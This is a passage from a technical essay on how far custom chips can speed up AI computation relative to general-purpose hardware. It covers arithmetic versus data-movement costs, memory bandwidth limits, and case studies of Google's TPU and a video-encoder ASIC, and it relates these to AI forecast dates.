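These factors are invented, but none is large compared with the examples above. If the true value of each could be half or double its estimate, s could be anywhere from 30, if all four estimates are too high, to 7,680, if all four are too low. Across that range, the forecast date varies by 10 years if a tenfold improvement in hardware takes four years, and by 39 years if it takes sixteen. Independent errors would partly cancel, but if each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, s is still typically off by a factor of four.

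The factors also depend on each other, which the simple product ignores. Take a 32-bit multiplication with 30 pJ of overhead, so that it costs 33.7 pJ in all:

- With 16-bit numbers, it costs 31.1 pJ, a saving of 8%.
- With the overhead shared among 64 multiplications, it costs about 4.2 pJ, eight times less.
- With both changes, it costs about 1.6 pJ, more than 21 times less.

A forecaster who measured the changes separately and multiplied their effects would predict about a ninefold gain. Lower precision saves far more once the overhead is removed, because overhead otherwise makes up most of the total.

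*Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) says that specialised hardware can improve energy efficiency by as much as 10,000 times over software on a general-purpose chip. Even if that figure is correct, the price of computing may fall much less. Electricity was only about 6% of the hourly cost of Sequoia, the supercomputer behind AI Impacts' price for TEPS, so eliminating its electricity use would have cut that cost by only about 6%. To lower the price much further, designers have to use the saved energy to do more arithmetic per chip, which requires an algorithm with enough parallel work.

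### What the algorithm has to be like

Large gains require a sequence of operations known in advance. If each result determines the next operation, the chip needs circuits to handle the choices, and units that should work in step have to wait for each other. The algorithm should also use each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices uses every number in 256 multiplications, whereas a breadth-first search, as in the Graph 500 test, does little with each link before moving on. Ceze and colleagues observed that many machine-learning calculations have regular structures and tolerate some loss of accuracy, so they suit special hardware well.

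The algorithm may also have to change. Older programs for assembling genomes spend most of their time filtering possible matches and little time aligning them. Special hardware would have made such a program only four to five times as fast, because memory speed limits the filtering. Darwin's designers cut the filtering time by a factor of 200, which left 560 times as many candidates to align. Alignment was now so fast that the whole program still became more than 200 times as fast. An observer who knew only the original program would have underestimated the speedup s by a factor of at least 40.

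A custom circuit does not guarantee any gain. Chi and colleagues took ordinary code for one layer of a neural network and used a standard tool to turn it into a circuit on an FPGA. The result was 108 times slower than a single CPU core. The circuit fetched 32 bits at a time over a connection that could carry 512, kept no data nearby for reuse, and did one step after another. After engineers fixed these faults, the same algorithm on the same FPGA ran 89 times faster than the CPU.

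A forecaster who does not know how human-level AI will work cannot estimate how precise its numbers must be, how often the program will reuse them or how regular its steps will be. The forecast may assume 10^15 FLOPS, but that figure includes none of this information. Precision alone could greatly affect energy use. On Horowitz's figures, the arithmetic for delivering a spike uses 3.7 pJ if it takes a full 32-bit multiplication, and about 120 times less if an 8-bit addition is enough.

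A chip can be somewhat programmable and still keep much of its speed advantage. In the 1980s, engineers built two machines to simulate the behaviour of chips. One had circuits fixed for each stage of the simulation and ran about 300 times as fast as a general-purpose computer of its day. The other, called MARS, used small programmable units and ran about 200 times as fast as a somewhat later computer. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the baselines differ. MARS could also run other tasks, such as speech recognition. Designers may therefore need to know only the general family of calculations a chip will run. Deep-learning chips get much of their speed gain from multiplying matrices quickly, and they keep that gain when the network changes, provided that the new network still consists mainly of matrix multiplications.

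### Algorithms that existing chips do not suit

An algorithm may also run more slowly on existing hardware than the hardware's FLOPS rating suggests. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks lost out for years partly because CPUs ran them badly. Capsule networks, a more recent example, are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together, but they run poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

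This affects the forecast through C, the price-performance of today's hardware. If human-level AI needs an algorithm that uses only 1% of a GPU's arithmetic units, a dollar buys a hundredth of the useful computation it would buy at full use, and the forecast date moves 8 to 32 years later. A chip built for the algorithm could recover most of the loss, but someone would have to build it first. Uncertainty about how well the algorithm fits existing chips can therefore move the date in either direction, whereas uncertainty about s can only bring it forward.

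Hooker expected specialised chips to make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path of research ideas". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models. Most of these use the transformer, a neural-network design that current AI chips run efficiently, and the paper warns that researchers might neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. The paper does not show that text diffusion would do better on other hardware.

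If Hooker is right, the first algorithm to reach human level will probably be one that existing chips already run well, because those are the ones researchers can afford to develop. The price of a GPU would then already reflect much of the speedup from special hardware, leaving less room for an unexpected gain. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, thought in 2023 that energy efficiency could still improve by several orders of magnitude, though the gains were becoming harder to reach.

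*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, in reply to Hooker, that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for a type of chip before it is widely available helps create a market for it. But according to Hooker, designing a chip is profitable only if it will be used for more than three years. Few unproven algorithms are sure to be used that long, so their supporters may first have to get good results on poorly suited chips.

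## Why moving data is harder to speed up

Leaving out instructions speeds up arithmetic, but it doesn't speed up sending data along a wire, because a wire doesn't use instructions. To send a bit, a chip has to charge the wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length, regardless of the kind of processor it leads to.

### Distance, edges and large memories

The formula for the energy used to switch a circuit, ½CV², also applies to wires. As a University of Pennsylvania lecture explains, a wire's capacitance, C, is proportional to its length, so sending a bit twice as far uses twice the energy. Amplifiers along the wire do not change this.

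Dally and Vishkin, in *On the Model of Computation*, debated whether computer scientists should count this cost when they compare algorithms. Dally argued that they should, and gave these figures:

| Step | Energy (pJ) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.02 | 0.15 ns |
| Move both numbers 1 mm | 1.9 | 0.4 ns |
| Move both numbers 40 mm, from corner to corner of a large chip | 77 | 16 ns |
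| Send both numbers off the chip | 320 | 6 ns per metre |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte memory on the chip | 0.64 | 0.3 ns |
| Read 64 bits from a 256-megabyte memory on the chip | 58 | 12.3 ns |

Moving the two numbers one millimetre uses 95 times as much energy as adding them. Of the 58 pJ for the larger memory, 57.4 pJ is used to carry the address and data across it.

A memory is a flat grid of cells, so the wires across it lengthen with the square root of its capacity. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, give a rough rule that the energy of an access also grows with the square root of capacity. Dally's larger memory holds about 33,000 times as much as the smaller one and uses 91 times the energy per access, compared with the 181 times that the rule predicts.

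Signals also take time to travel. Light takes 3.3 ns to travel a metre in a vacuum and Dally's off-chip signals take 6 ns, so no cable of the same length could be more than 1.8 times as fast. Signals on a chip are far slower than light because the thin wires have high resistance. Thicker wires are faster, but fewer fit on the chip. Over long distances, the main way to cut the delay is to shorten the path.

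The last limit is the room for connections at the chip's edge. Doubling the side of a square chip quadruples the room for circuits but only doubles the length of the edge. A lecture from the OpenPOWER Foundation quotes yearly growth rates that Dally and John Poulton gave in 1998, which were 71% for what a chip could compute, 28% for the bandwidth leaving it and 11% for its number of pins. Over ten years, those rates would multiply computing by 214, bandwidth by 12 and pins by 3.

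### What a fixed circuit saves when data comes from memory

Computers use two main kinds of memory. SRAM is fast, takes up a lot of space and usually sits on the processor chip. DRAM is denser and cheaper, and sits on separate chips. Reading a 32-bit number at 45 nm takes 5 pJ from a small SRAM and 640 pJ from DRAM, according to Horowitz's figures, repeated in slides by the engineer Vivienne Sze.

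Suppose a programmable processor spends 26 pJ on control and registers for each 32-bit addition, as in the earlier example, and a fixed circuit spends nothing on them. One of the two numbers has to come from somewhere:

| Where the number is | Programmable processor (pJ) | Fixed circuit (pJ) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at the adder | 26.1 | 0.1 | 261-fold |
| In a small SRAM on the chip | 31.1 | 5.1 | 6-fold |
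| In DRAM | 666.1 | 640.1 | 4% |

Newer chips use less energy for both computation and memory access, but the imbalance between the two is similar. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts a DRAM access at about 5 pJ per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number uses about 80 pJ, more than 500 times the energy of a 16-bit operation.

Adding parallel circuits does not help either, because each one still has to fetch its data. At 640 pJ per read, one watt supports 1.6 billion reads a second, however many arithmetic units share them. Pedram and colleagues estimate that memory uses well over half the power of a typical computer, so replacing only the part that computes would less than double the machine's efficiency. They accept that some accelerators are 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors, but only on tasks that leave DRAM idle almost all the time.

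Software can reduce the number of trips to DRAM for some tasks. Multiplying two large n × n matrices in the obvious order takes about n³ trips. Working on blocks of b × b numbers that fit on the chip takes about 2n³/b + 2n², which is 62 times fewer when n is 4,096 and b is 128. Ordinary processors use the same method, so their prices already reflect much of this gain.

### The memory wall

Engineers saw the problem coming long before AI chips. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, considered a processor with a cache, a small fast memory that keeps recently used data close by. If the cache holds the required data with probability p, the average access takes

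t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where t_c is the time to read the cache and t_m the time to read DRAM. They set p at 99%, t_c at one processor cycle and t_m at four, which gives an average of 1.03 cycles. But processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%, so each trip to DRAM would take more and more cycles. They projected an average of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. If one instruction in five uses memory, then once the average passes five cycles the memory alone sets the speed of the program, and a faster processor makes no difference.

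Wulf and McKee thought their prediction was "probably wrong", and its dates did turn out to be wrong. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* objects that they held fixed the share of memory accesses that miss the cache. Processors also stopped improving at 80% a year. By Thompson and Spanuth's figures, the rate had fallen to 8% by 2008 to 2013, barely above the 7% that Wulf and McKee assumed for DRAM. Wulf and McKee also said that every remedy they knew of gave a one-time boost to bandwidth or latency. That is still useful to forecasters, because such a boost raises C once in the formula for the forecast date and leaves R unchanged.

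In "Latency Lags Bandwidth", Patterson (2004) compared improvements in processors, memory, networks and disks over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth had improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, but latency by a factor of only 4 to 20. A designer can double bandwidth by adding a second set of wires, but this doesn't reduce latency, because the first bit still takes just as long to arrive.

The 2015 claim doesn't distinguish bandwidth from latency, but spending more increases bandwidth much more readily than it reduces latency. How much latency matters depends on the program. A breadth-first search usually has many vertices waiting, so the machine can send thousands of requests at once and process the answers as they arrive. A program that follows a single chain of records has to wait for each record before it can request the next.

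### The roofline rule

Whether a faster arithmetic unit helps at all depends on how much work the program does with each byte it fetches. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity and measure it in FLOPs (here a count of operations, not a rate) per byte. The roofline rule, as Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, state it, is

attainable speed = the lesser of peak computation and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

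A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to read all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and use each in one multiplication and one addition. It also reads a cache of results it has already computed from the text so far. Each user has a separate cache.

The example here is Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, running on a chip that Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU in *Efficient LLM Inference*. The chip has a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS, 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so it needs to do about 560 FLOPs for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. The table leaves out delays between chips and the small amount of arithmetic on the cache.

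| | One user | 38 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each user's text (tokens) | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Chips needed to hold the data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Data read to give every user one token | 71 GB | 96 GB | 238 GB |
| FLOPs per byte | 2 | 56 | 589 |
| Share of peak computation in use | 0.35% | 10% | 100% |
| Gain if arithmetic becomes 1,000 times as fast | none | none | 5% |
| Gain if bandwidth becomes 10 times as high | tenfold | tenfold | none |

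A single user gets about 57 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. Serving 38 users together spreads each read of the weights over 38 tokens, but the users' caches fill the chip's memory. Only the third case runs the arithmetic units at their peak, and making them a thousand times faster would speed it up by only 5% before bandwidth became the limit.

The middle column is typical of larger models too. Davies and colleagues calculated that, with 32 users, Llama 3 405B performs 42 FLOPs per byte and DeepSeek V3 performs 90, both far below 560. When a model reads a prompt, however, it processes all the tokens at once, so it uses each weight for thousands of tokens and computation is usually the limit.

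Memory bandwidth would probably limit the speed of a brain-like machine. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse. If each spike requires one byte from memory, the machine would do 1 to 100 FLOPs per byte, and a custom chip that only did arithmetic faster would not speed it up.

### When a task mixes the two

Many tasks alternate between computing and waiting for data. Amdahl's law gives the gain when different parts of a task speed up by different amounts. If computation takes a share f of the original time and becomes s₁ times as fast, while communication takes the rest and becomes s₂ times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

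1 / (f/s₁ + (1 − f)/s₂)

Suppose computation takes 90% of the time. A thousandfold gain in computation alone gives

1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1/1) ≈ 9.9

After this change, the machine spends 99% of its time on communication. If communication also becomes ten times as fast, the result is

1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1/10) ≈ 92

The tenfold gain in communication therefore contributes nearly as large a factor as the thousandfold gain in computation. If hardware improves tenfold every four years, a forecaster who put the full thousandfold gain into s would move the date 12 years earlier. The correct shift is 4 years with the gain in computation alone and 8 years with both gains. If hardware instead improves tenfold every sixteen years, the three shifts are 48, 16 and 31 years.

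Amdahl's law adds the time spent fetching data to the time spent computing, while the roofline rule assumes the machine does both at once, so only the slower one counts. If they overlapped perfectly, the two results would be 9 and 90 instead of 9.9 and 92.

### What custom design can do for communication

A designer who knows in advance where the data will go can speed up communication in several ways:

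| Change | Bandwidth | Latency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place circuits that exchange data side by side | Higher | Lower | Suits only algorithms that mostly pass results to neighbours |
| Keep all data in SRAM on the chip | Much higher | Lower | Far less capacity |
| Stack DRAM beside or on top of the processor | Much higher | Little change | Heat and price, and in some designs capacity |
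| Put small processors inside the memory chips | Higher | Lower | Less dense memory, and data must divide into small pieces |
| Replace electrical links with optical ones | Higher over long distances | Little change | Extra parts and energy to convert the signal |
| Build the network for one traffic pattern | Varies | Lower | Poorer performance on other patterns |

Keeping data on the chip gives the largest gain. Davies and colleagues modelled an SRAM-only chip with a bandwidth of 117 terabytes per second, 29 times that of their DRAM-based chip and comparable to many gains in arithmetic. But the chip holds only 512 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B would need about 137 of them, compared with one DRAM-based chip. For users who accept slow replies, they found SRAM-only designs nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM, using tokens per watt as a stand-in for cost. Cerebras and Groq both built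 SRAM-only chips and later had to add external DRAM, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

Capacity would matter even more for a machine the size of a brain. At one byte per synapse, AI Impacts' range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses would fill roughly 1,900 to 3,300 of the DRAM-based chips, or 350,000 to 625,000 of the SRAM ones. The DRAM machine would have more than ten times the memory bandwidth needed for the highest estimate of the brain's spiking, if it stores each neuron's synapses together and reads them in long runs. On these assumptions, which leave out traffic between chips, SRAM would mostly add speed that the machine could not use.

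Stacked DRAM is less of a sacrifice. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips on top of one another right next to the processor, with a thousand or more connections between them and the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of the newest type carries 1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for an ordinary memory module. Both have a latency between 10 and 100 ns. HBM also saves energy. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a Google paper, reports that between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, the energy of an addition fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 and that of a wire by less than 2, while the energy of a DRAM access fell by a factor of 6.3, thanks to HBM.

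A change in packaging can improve communication faster than shrinking transistors improves arithmetic. This is good evidence against assuming that arithmetic always improves faster. It is weaker evidence that custom hardware will bring an unexpected speedup, because GPUs also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a forecast based on GPU prices already includes its effect. The price of HBM per unit of bandwidth also rose 35% between 2023 and 2025.

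Stacking DRAM directly on the processor could raise bandwidth further. Davies and colleagues assumed 30 terabytes per second for such a chip, but only 36 gigabytes of capacity. A stack is hard to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest, among other solutions, running the arithmetic units slowly, which loses little speed when they would otherwise be waiting for data. Small processors inside the memory chips offer 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, but software must then split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson found this too hard for large language models in data centres.

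Optical links save energy mainly over longer distances. Slides by Shalf estimate 2.2 pJ per bit for an optical link inside a chip package, which is within the range of 1 to 10 pJ that *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives for sending a bit off a chip by any means. Light in glass takes about 5 ns to cover a metre, barely less than Dally's figure for an electrical signal, so latency hardly changes. Optical switches can also rearrange a network to suit each job, which recovers some of the flexibility lost when designers fix a network for one traffic pattern. Jouppi (2023) describes the first supercomputer to use such switches in production, built from Google's fourth-generation TPUs.

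Once memory is fast, the delay in communication between chips becomes the main obstacle. When many chips share a model, they have to stop and combine their results several times in each layer. Davies and colleagues assumed three stops per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each for groups of more than 16 chips. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so the stops take 360 microseconds per token. With 128 of the DRAM-based chips, reading the weights takes another 137 microseconds.

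- Memory with 7.5 times the bandwidth makes each token only 1.3 times as fast.
- Stops that take 0.2 microseconds, also a 7.5-fold improvement, make it 2.7 times as fast.
- Both together make it 7.5 times as fast.

Davies and colleagues assumed the shorter stop for groups of fewer than 16 chips, so achieving it with 128 would be difficult. Custom networks can come closer to it than general ones. For example, Davies and colleagues cite a delay of 50 ns between neighbouring chips in Anton, a supercomputer for simulating molecules. Ma and Patterson also suggest combining results as they travel through the network, which would improve both bandwidth and latency. Another of their suggestions is to add direct links between distant chips, which would cut latency but might reduce bandwidth.

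Much larger gains are conceivable with new manufacturing methods. Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing*, proposed building logic and memory in fine, closely connected layers and claimed that this would make data-heavy programs 1,000 times as energy-efficient. That would make the gain in communication comparable to many of the gains in arithmetic. But the proposal also depends on new kinds of transistor and memory, so a project could not get these gains by ordering a custom chip from an existing factory.

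However, no law of physics requires wires to use as much energy as they do today. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, a forum post, points out that the thermodynamic minimum for sending a bit from one place to another is zero. Better engineering could therefore lower the energy a great deal. Delay does have a physical minimum, because no signal can travel faster than light.

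## The same task on general and custom chips

Some engineers have run the same task on several kinds of chip and recorded where the time and energy went. Their results show how much of a custom chip's theoretical advantage is achieved in practice, and how much of it comes from arithmetic rather than moving data.

### A video encoder, customised step by step

*Understanding sources of inefficiency in general-purpose chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2010) compared a chip with four general-purpose processors to an ASIC on the same task, compressing high-definition video into the H.264 format. The ASIC needed 500 times less energy per frame and 500 times less chip area to reach the same speed. The team then customised the general-purpose processors in two stages to find out where the gap came from. They revised some of their figures in 2011, and the figures below come from that version.

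To save space, the encoder describes each block of a frame by pointing to a similar block in another frame. Most of its work is therefore searching for good matches.

| Part of the encoder | Share of energy at the start | Speedup from the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best match for each block | 52% | about 15 |
| Refine the match to a fraction of a pixel | 40% | about 30 |
| Predict blocks from their neighbours and simplify the result | 6% | about 10 |
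| Pack the result into as few bits as possible | 1.7% | 1.1 |

In the first stage, the team added features that many ordinary processors and GPUs already have. One instruction could now process 8 to 18 numbers, the processor could start two or three operations per cycle, and some common sequences of operations became single instructions. The encoder became 14 times as fast for its area and used a tenth of the energy, but that was still 50 times as much as the ASIC used.

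Generic parallelism closed only part of the gap because the encoder's arithmetic uses so little energy. One operation on its 8- to 16-bit integers takes less than 1 pJ, while an instruction on the original processors took about 140 pJ. Even when each instruction did more than ten operations, about 90% of the energy still went to overhead. Reducing that share would take hundreds of operations per instruction, and a general-purpose processor cannot efficiently supply one instruction with that much data.

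In the second stage, the team built units that were each designed for one part of the encoder. The unit for finding matches compares all 256 pixels of a 16 × 16 block in a single cycle. Ordinary registers could not deliver the pixels fast enough, so the team placed storage beside the unit. This storage can shift the whole image by one pixel in any of four directions, so moving to the next possible match takes one shift instead of a long series of reads. This part of the encoder became 200 to 300 times as efficient as on the original processors. The encoder as a whole matched the ASIC's speed and came within a factor of three of its energy use.

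Moving pixels from storage to an arithmetic unit counts as communication, even over a fraction of a millimetre. Custom hardware greatly improved communication at that distance, and the arithmetic gain would have been impossible without that improvement. So the 2015 claim that communication gains less than computation from custom hardware cannot be true of all communication, though it is more plausible for data that comes from far away. Hameed and colleagues expected an ASIC and a processor to use similar amounts of energy on any task where memory uses most of the energy.

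The last row of the table shows how a small part of a task can limit the total saving. Each step in packing the bits depends on the one before, so parallel circuits hardly help. If a custom chip had cut the energy of everything else 500-fold but left this part unchanged, the energy of the whole encoder would have fallen only 53-fold. The team had to redesign the packing algorithm as well as its circuits, and even then packing became only 17 times as fast.

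A forecaster should hesitate to use 500 for s in the formula. Hameed and colleagues chose video encoding because it clearly shows the advantage of ASICs, so it doesn't represent tasks in general. They also noted that general-purpose processors are much more cost-effective than ASICs because they sell in much larger numbers.

### More arithmetic, slower memory

Google's first TPU could do far more arithmetic than the CPU and GPU that Google was using in the same data centres, but it had a slower connection to memory. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the three on real work, which makes it a test of the relative importance of computation and communication.

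| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU (one of two chips on a card) | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing generation | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 145 | 150 | 75 |

The TPU had 33 times the GPU's peak arithmetic rate and about a fifth of its bandwidth. Part of the arithmetic advantage came from lower precision, since the TPU's figure is for 8-bit integers and the other figures are for floating-point numbers.

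The test used six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's demand for inference, which means running a trained network. Two were perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech, and two were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. To keep its arithmetic units from waiting, the TPU had to do about 1,350 operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition, for each byte of weights it read.

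| Network | Operations per byte of weights | Share of the TPU's peak reached | Speed relative to the CPU | Speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron 0 | 200 | 13% | 41 | 17 |
| Perceptron 1 | 168 | 11% | 18.5 | 60 |
| LSTM 0 | 64 | 4% | 3.5 | 8 |
| LSTM 1 | 96 | 3% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Convolutional 0 | 2,888 | 93% | 40 | 25 |
| Convolutional 1 | 1,750 | 15% | 71 | 26 |

On average, weighting each network by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks, the perceptrons and LSTMs, which made up about 90% of the TPU's work. On those four, the chip spent 44 to 62% of its cycles waiting for weights. The second convolutional network fell short of the chip's peak speed mainly for other reasons, including that some of its layers were too narrow to fill the grid of multipliers.

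The TPU outperformed the GPU on tasks limited by memory bandwidth, despite having a fifth of the bandwidth, because it needed less data. On perceptron 0, the GPU read 32-bit weights and used each one for 16 requests, while the TPU read 8-bit weights and used each one for 200. The TPU therefore read 50 times less weight data per request, which more than made up for its slower memory. The application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The TPU could process 200 requests together within that limit partly because its arithmetic was fast, while the GPU missed the limit with 64. Faster computation thus reduced the need for communication, an effect left out of forecasts that treat the two separately.

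Jouppi and colleagues then used a performance model to study what would have improved the chip. The model's results were within about 8% of measurements on the real TPU, on average.

- A clock four times as fast did almost nothing for the perceptrons and LSTMs, and roughly doubled the speed of the convolutional networks.
- A grid with four times as many multipliers made the average slightly worse, because more of the grid went unused.
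- Memory with four times the bandwidth tripled the average speed.

They also modelled a TPU with GDDR5, the type of memory in the K80, which would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold. In the model, average speed rose by a factor of 2.6, or 3.9 when weighted by use. Including the time the TPU spends exchanging data with its host computer reduced these factors to 1.9 and 3.2. The new memory would have added only about 10 watts per chip, but the team didn't have time in its short schedule to design the connection.

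With the better memory, the TPU would have been roughly 25 to 50 times as fast as the GPU, a range that includes its 33-fold lead in peak arithmetic. So the custom arithmetic could have delivered about its rated speedup, but only with the better memory. This supports the expectation that custom hardware speeds up arithmetic more readily than communication. But it doesn't show that communication is hard to speed up with custom design, since the improved TPU would only have used memory that GPUs already had.

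Google did not publish what the chips cost, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a substitute. For whole servers, the TPU's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the GPU's and 17 to 34 times the CPU's. Without the host computer's power, the ratios were 25 to 29 and 41 to 83. The whole-server figures are the better guide to price, because a TPU can't work without a host. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) reports Google's claim that the gain equaled seven years of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At one doubling every two years, that is a factor of about 11.

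A forecaster who took s from the peak ratings would have used 33 instead of about 15. The forecast date would then be off by about a year and a half if hardware improves tenfold every four years, and by more than five years if the same improvement takes sixteen.

### Which rival to choose

The TPU's advantage depends heavily on which chip it is compared with and under what conditions. On perceptron 0, the TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU and 17 times as fast as the GPU under the 7-millisecond deadline. With no deadline and each chip at its maximum speed, the ratios were about half as large, at 21 and 8. Conversation with users requires quick replies, but a project running AI workers overnight might not need them.

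Software made a similar difference. Google's engineers had rewritten only one of the six networks to use 8-bit integers on the CPU, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues left this result out of their main comparison to keep all the CPU figures in floating point. They acknowledged that a similar gain on every network would reduce the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Most of the advantage that would disappear is unrelated to the TPU's circuits. Chip designers have more reason to tune software for their new chip than for the one it replaces.

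How ordinary chips compare also depends on the test. A set of test programs called Fathom had shown GPUs running neural networks much faster than CPUs, but Google found the K80 GPU only slightly faster than the Haswell CPU on an unweighted average. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the Fathom tests used a four-core CPU without its instructions for processing several numbers at once, and set no limit on response time.

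The strongest complaint was about the GPU's age. Nvidia had started designing the K80's circuits in 2009, and they were two generations old by the time Google published its results in 2017. The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* called the test "not precisely a fair comparison", but accepted that Google must have considered these chips when it decided to build its own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* reported Nvidia's reply that its newer P40 could beat the TPU. DV Hardware's *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims*, however, concluded that the TPU was still almost twice as fast.

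Both could be right, depending on which resource the task needs most. According to Nvidia's specifications, the P40 has a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's, but ten times the memory bandwidth. The roofline rule implies that it could run the perceptrons and LSTMs 3.5 to 10 times as fast as the TPU, if it could handle equally large groups of requests. The TPU could be twice as fast on a convolutional network that reuses its weights enough. These are upper limits, and Jouppi and colleagues noted that nobody knew how much of the P40's peak would be available within the deadline. The P40 also uses up to 250 watts, more than three times as much as the TPU, and is made with a newer, 16 nm process.

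A forecaster has to measure s against the hardware that C is based on. Someone who priced a K80 in 2015 should therefore compare the TPU with a K80, however old the K80's design. For someone who priced a P40 in 2017, s would be much smaller, and it might be 1 on tasks limited by bandwidth.

The degree of customisation matters too. Microsoft's Catapult project ran convolutional networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange. These FPGAs, also from the 28 nm generation, were 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core server, while the TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better server. Jouppi and colleagues called this a comparison of apples and oranges, but such a wide difference suggests that FPGAs lose much of the gain from a fixed circuit. Google had started its own project with FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs.

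### Better design or newer manufacturing

When a custom chip and the chip it is compared with come from different manufacturing generations, a direct comparison combines the effects of design and manufacturing. In *Defying Moore*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Davies and Sankaralingam (2025) tried to separate these effects for deep learning. They used mathematical models, a simulated chip and measurements of real GPUs.

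The first model estimates what a chip gains from newer manufacturing if its design stays the same. It applies Amdahl's law to three shares of the original running time, which are limited by computation (r_c), memory bandwidth (r_b) and other delays (r_d) and have the speedups s_c, s_b and s_d:

speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_d/s_d)

Between the 12 nm and 3 nm generations, a chip of the same size gains room for 6.7 times as much arithmetic, and its circuits run about 2.2 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. The model keeps s_b at 1, because designers can attach the same fast memory to an old chip or a new one. For other delays, one of the article's assumptions is that speed grows with the square root of the available area, which makes s_d about 2.6. Davies and Sankaralingam took 64% computation and 10% other delays as representative of large language models, which leaves 26% for bandwidth:

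1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of manufacturing improve arithmetic 14.5-fold, but the program runs only 2.9 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, it would run only 3.3 times as fast. If memory bandwidth also doubled, the 2.9-fold speedup would rise to 4.7-fold, so it is low mostly because bandwidth is held fixed. That assumption is useful for isolating the effect of manufacturing, but it is not a forecast of future chips, which usually come with better memory.

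To test the model, Davies and Sankaralingam predicted how much faster Nvidia's A100 GPU would be than its predecessor, the V100, this time including the A100's higher bandwidth. For the language model BERT, they predicted a factor of 2.3 and measured 2.1. The prediction was least accurate for a recommendation system, where they predicted 1.8 and measured 1.2. None of the six predictions was too low, so the model may slightly overestimate the gains from new hardware. The 64% figure is also based on BERT. For a model that writes text for one user at a time, where memory is the main limit on speed, the same formula gives almost no gain from newer manufacturing alone.

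The second part of the article is about whether a better design can make up for older manufacturing. Davies and Sankaralingam designed Galileo, a 12 nm chip for deep learning, in two sizes. They compared the smaller with the A100 GPU and the larger with the A100's successor, the H100.

| | Smaller Galileo | A100 | Larger Galileo | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing generation | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
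| Chip area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

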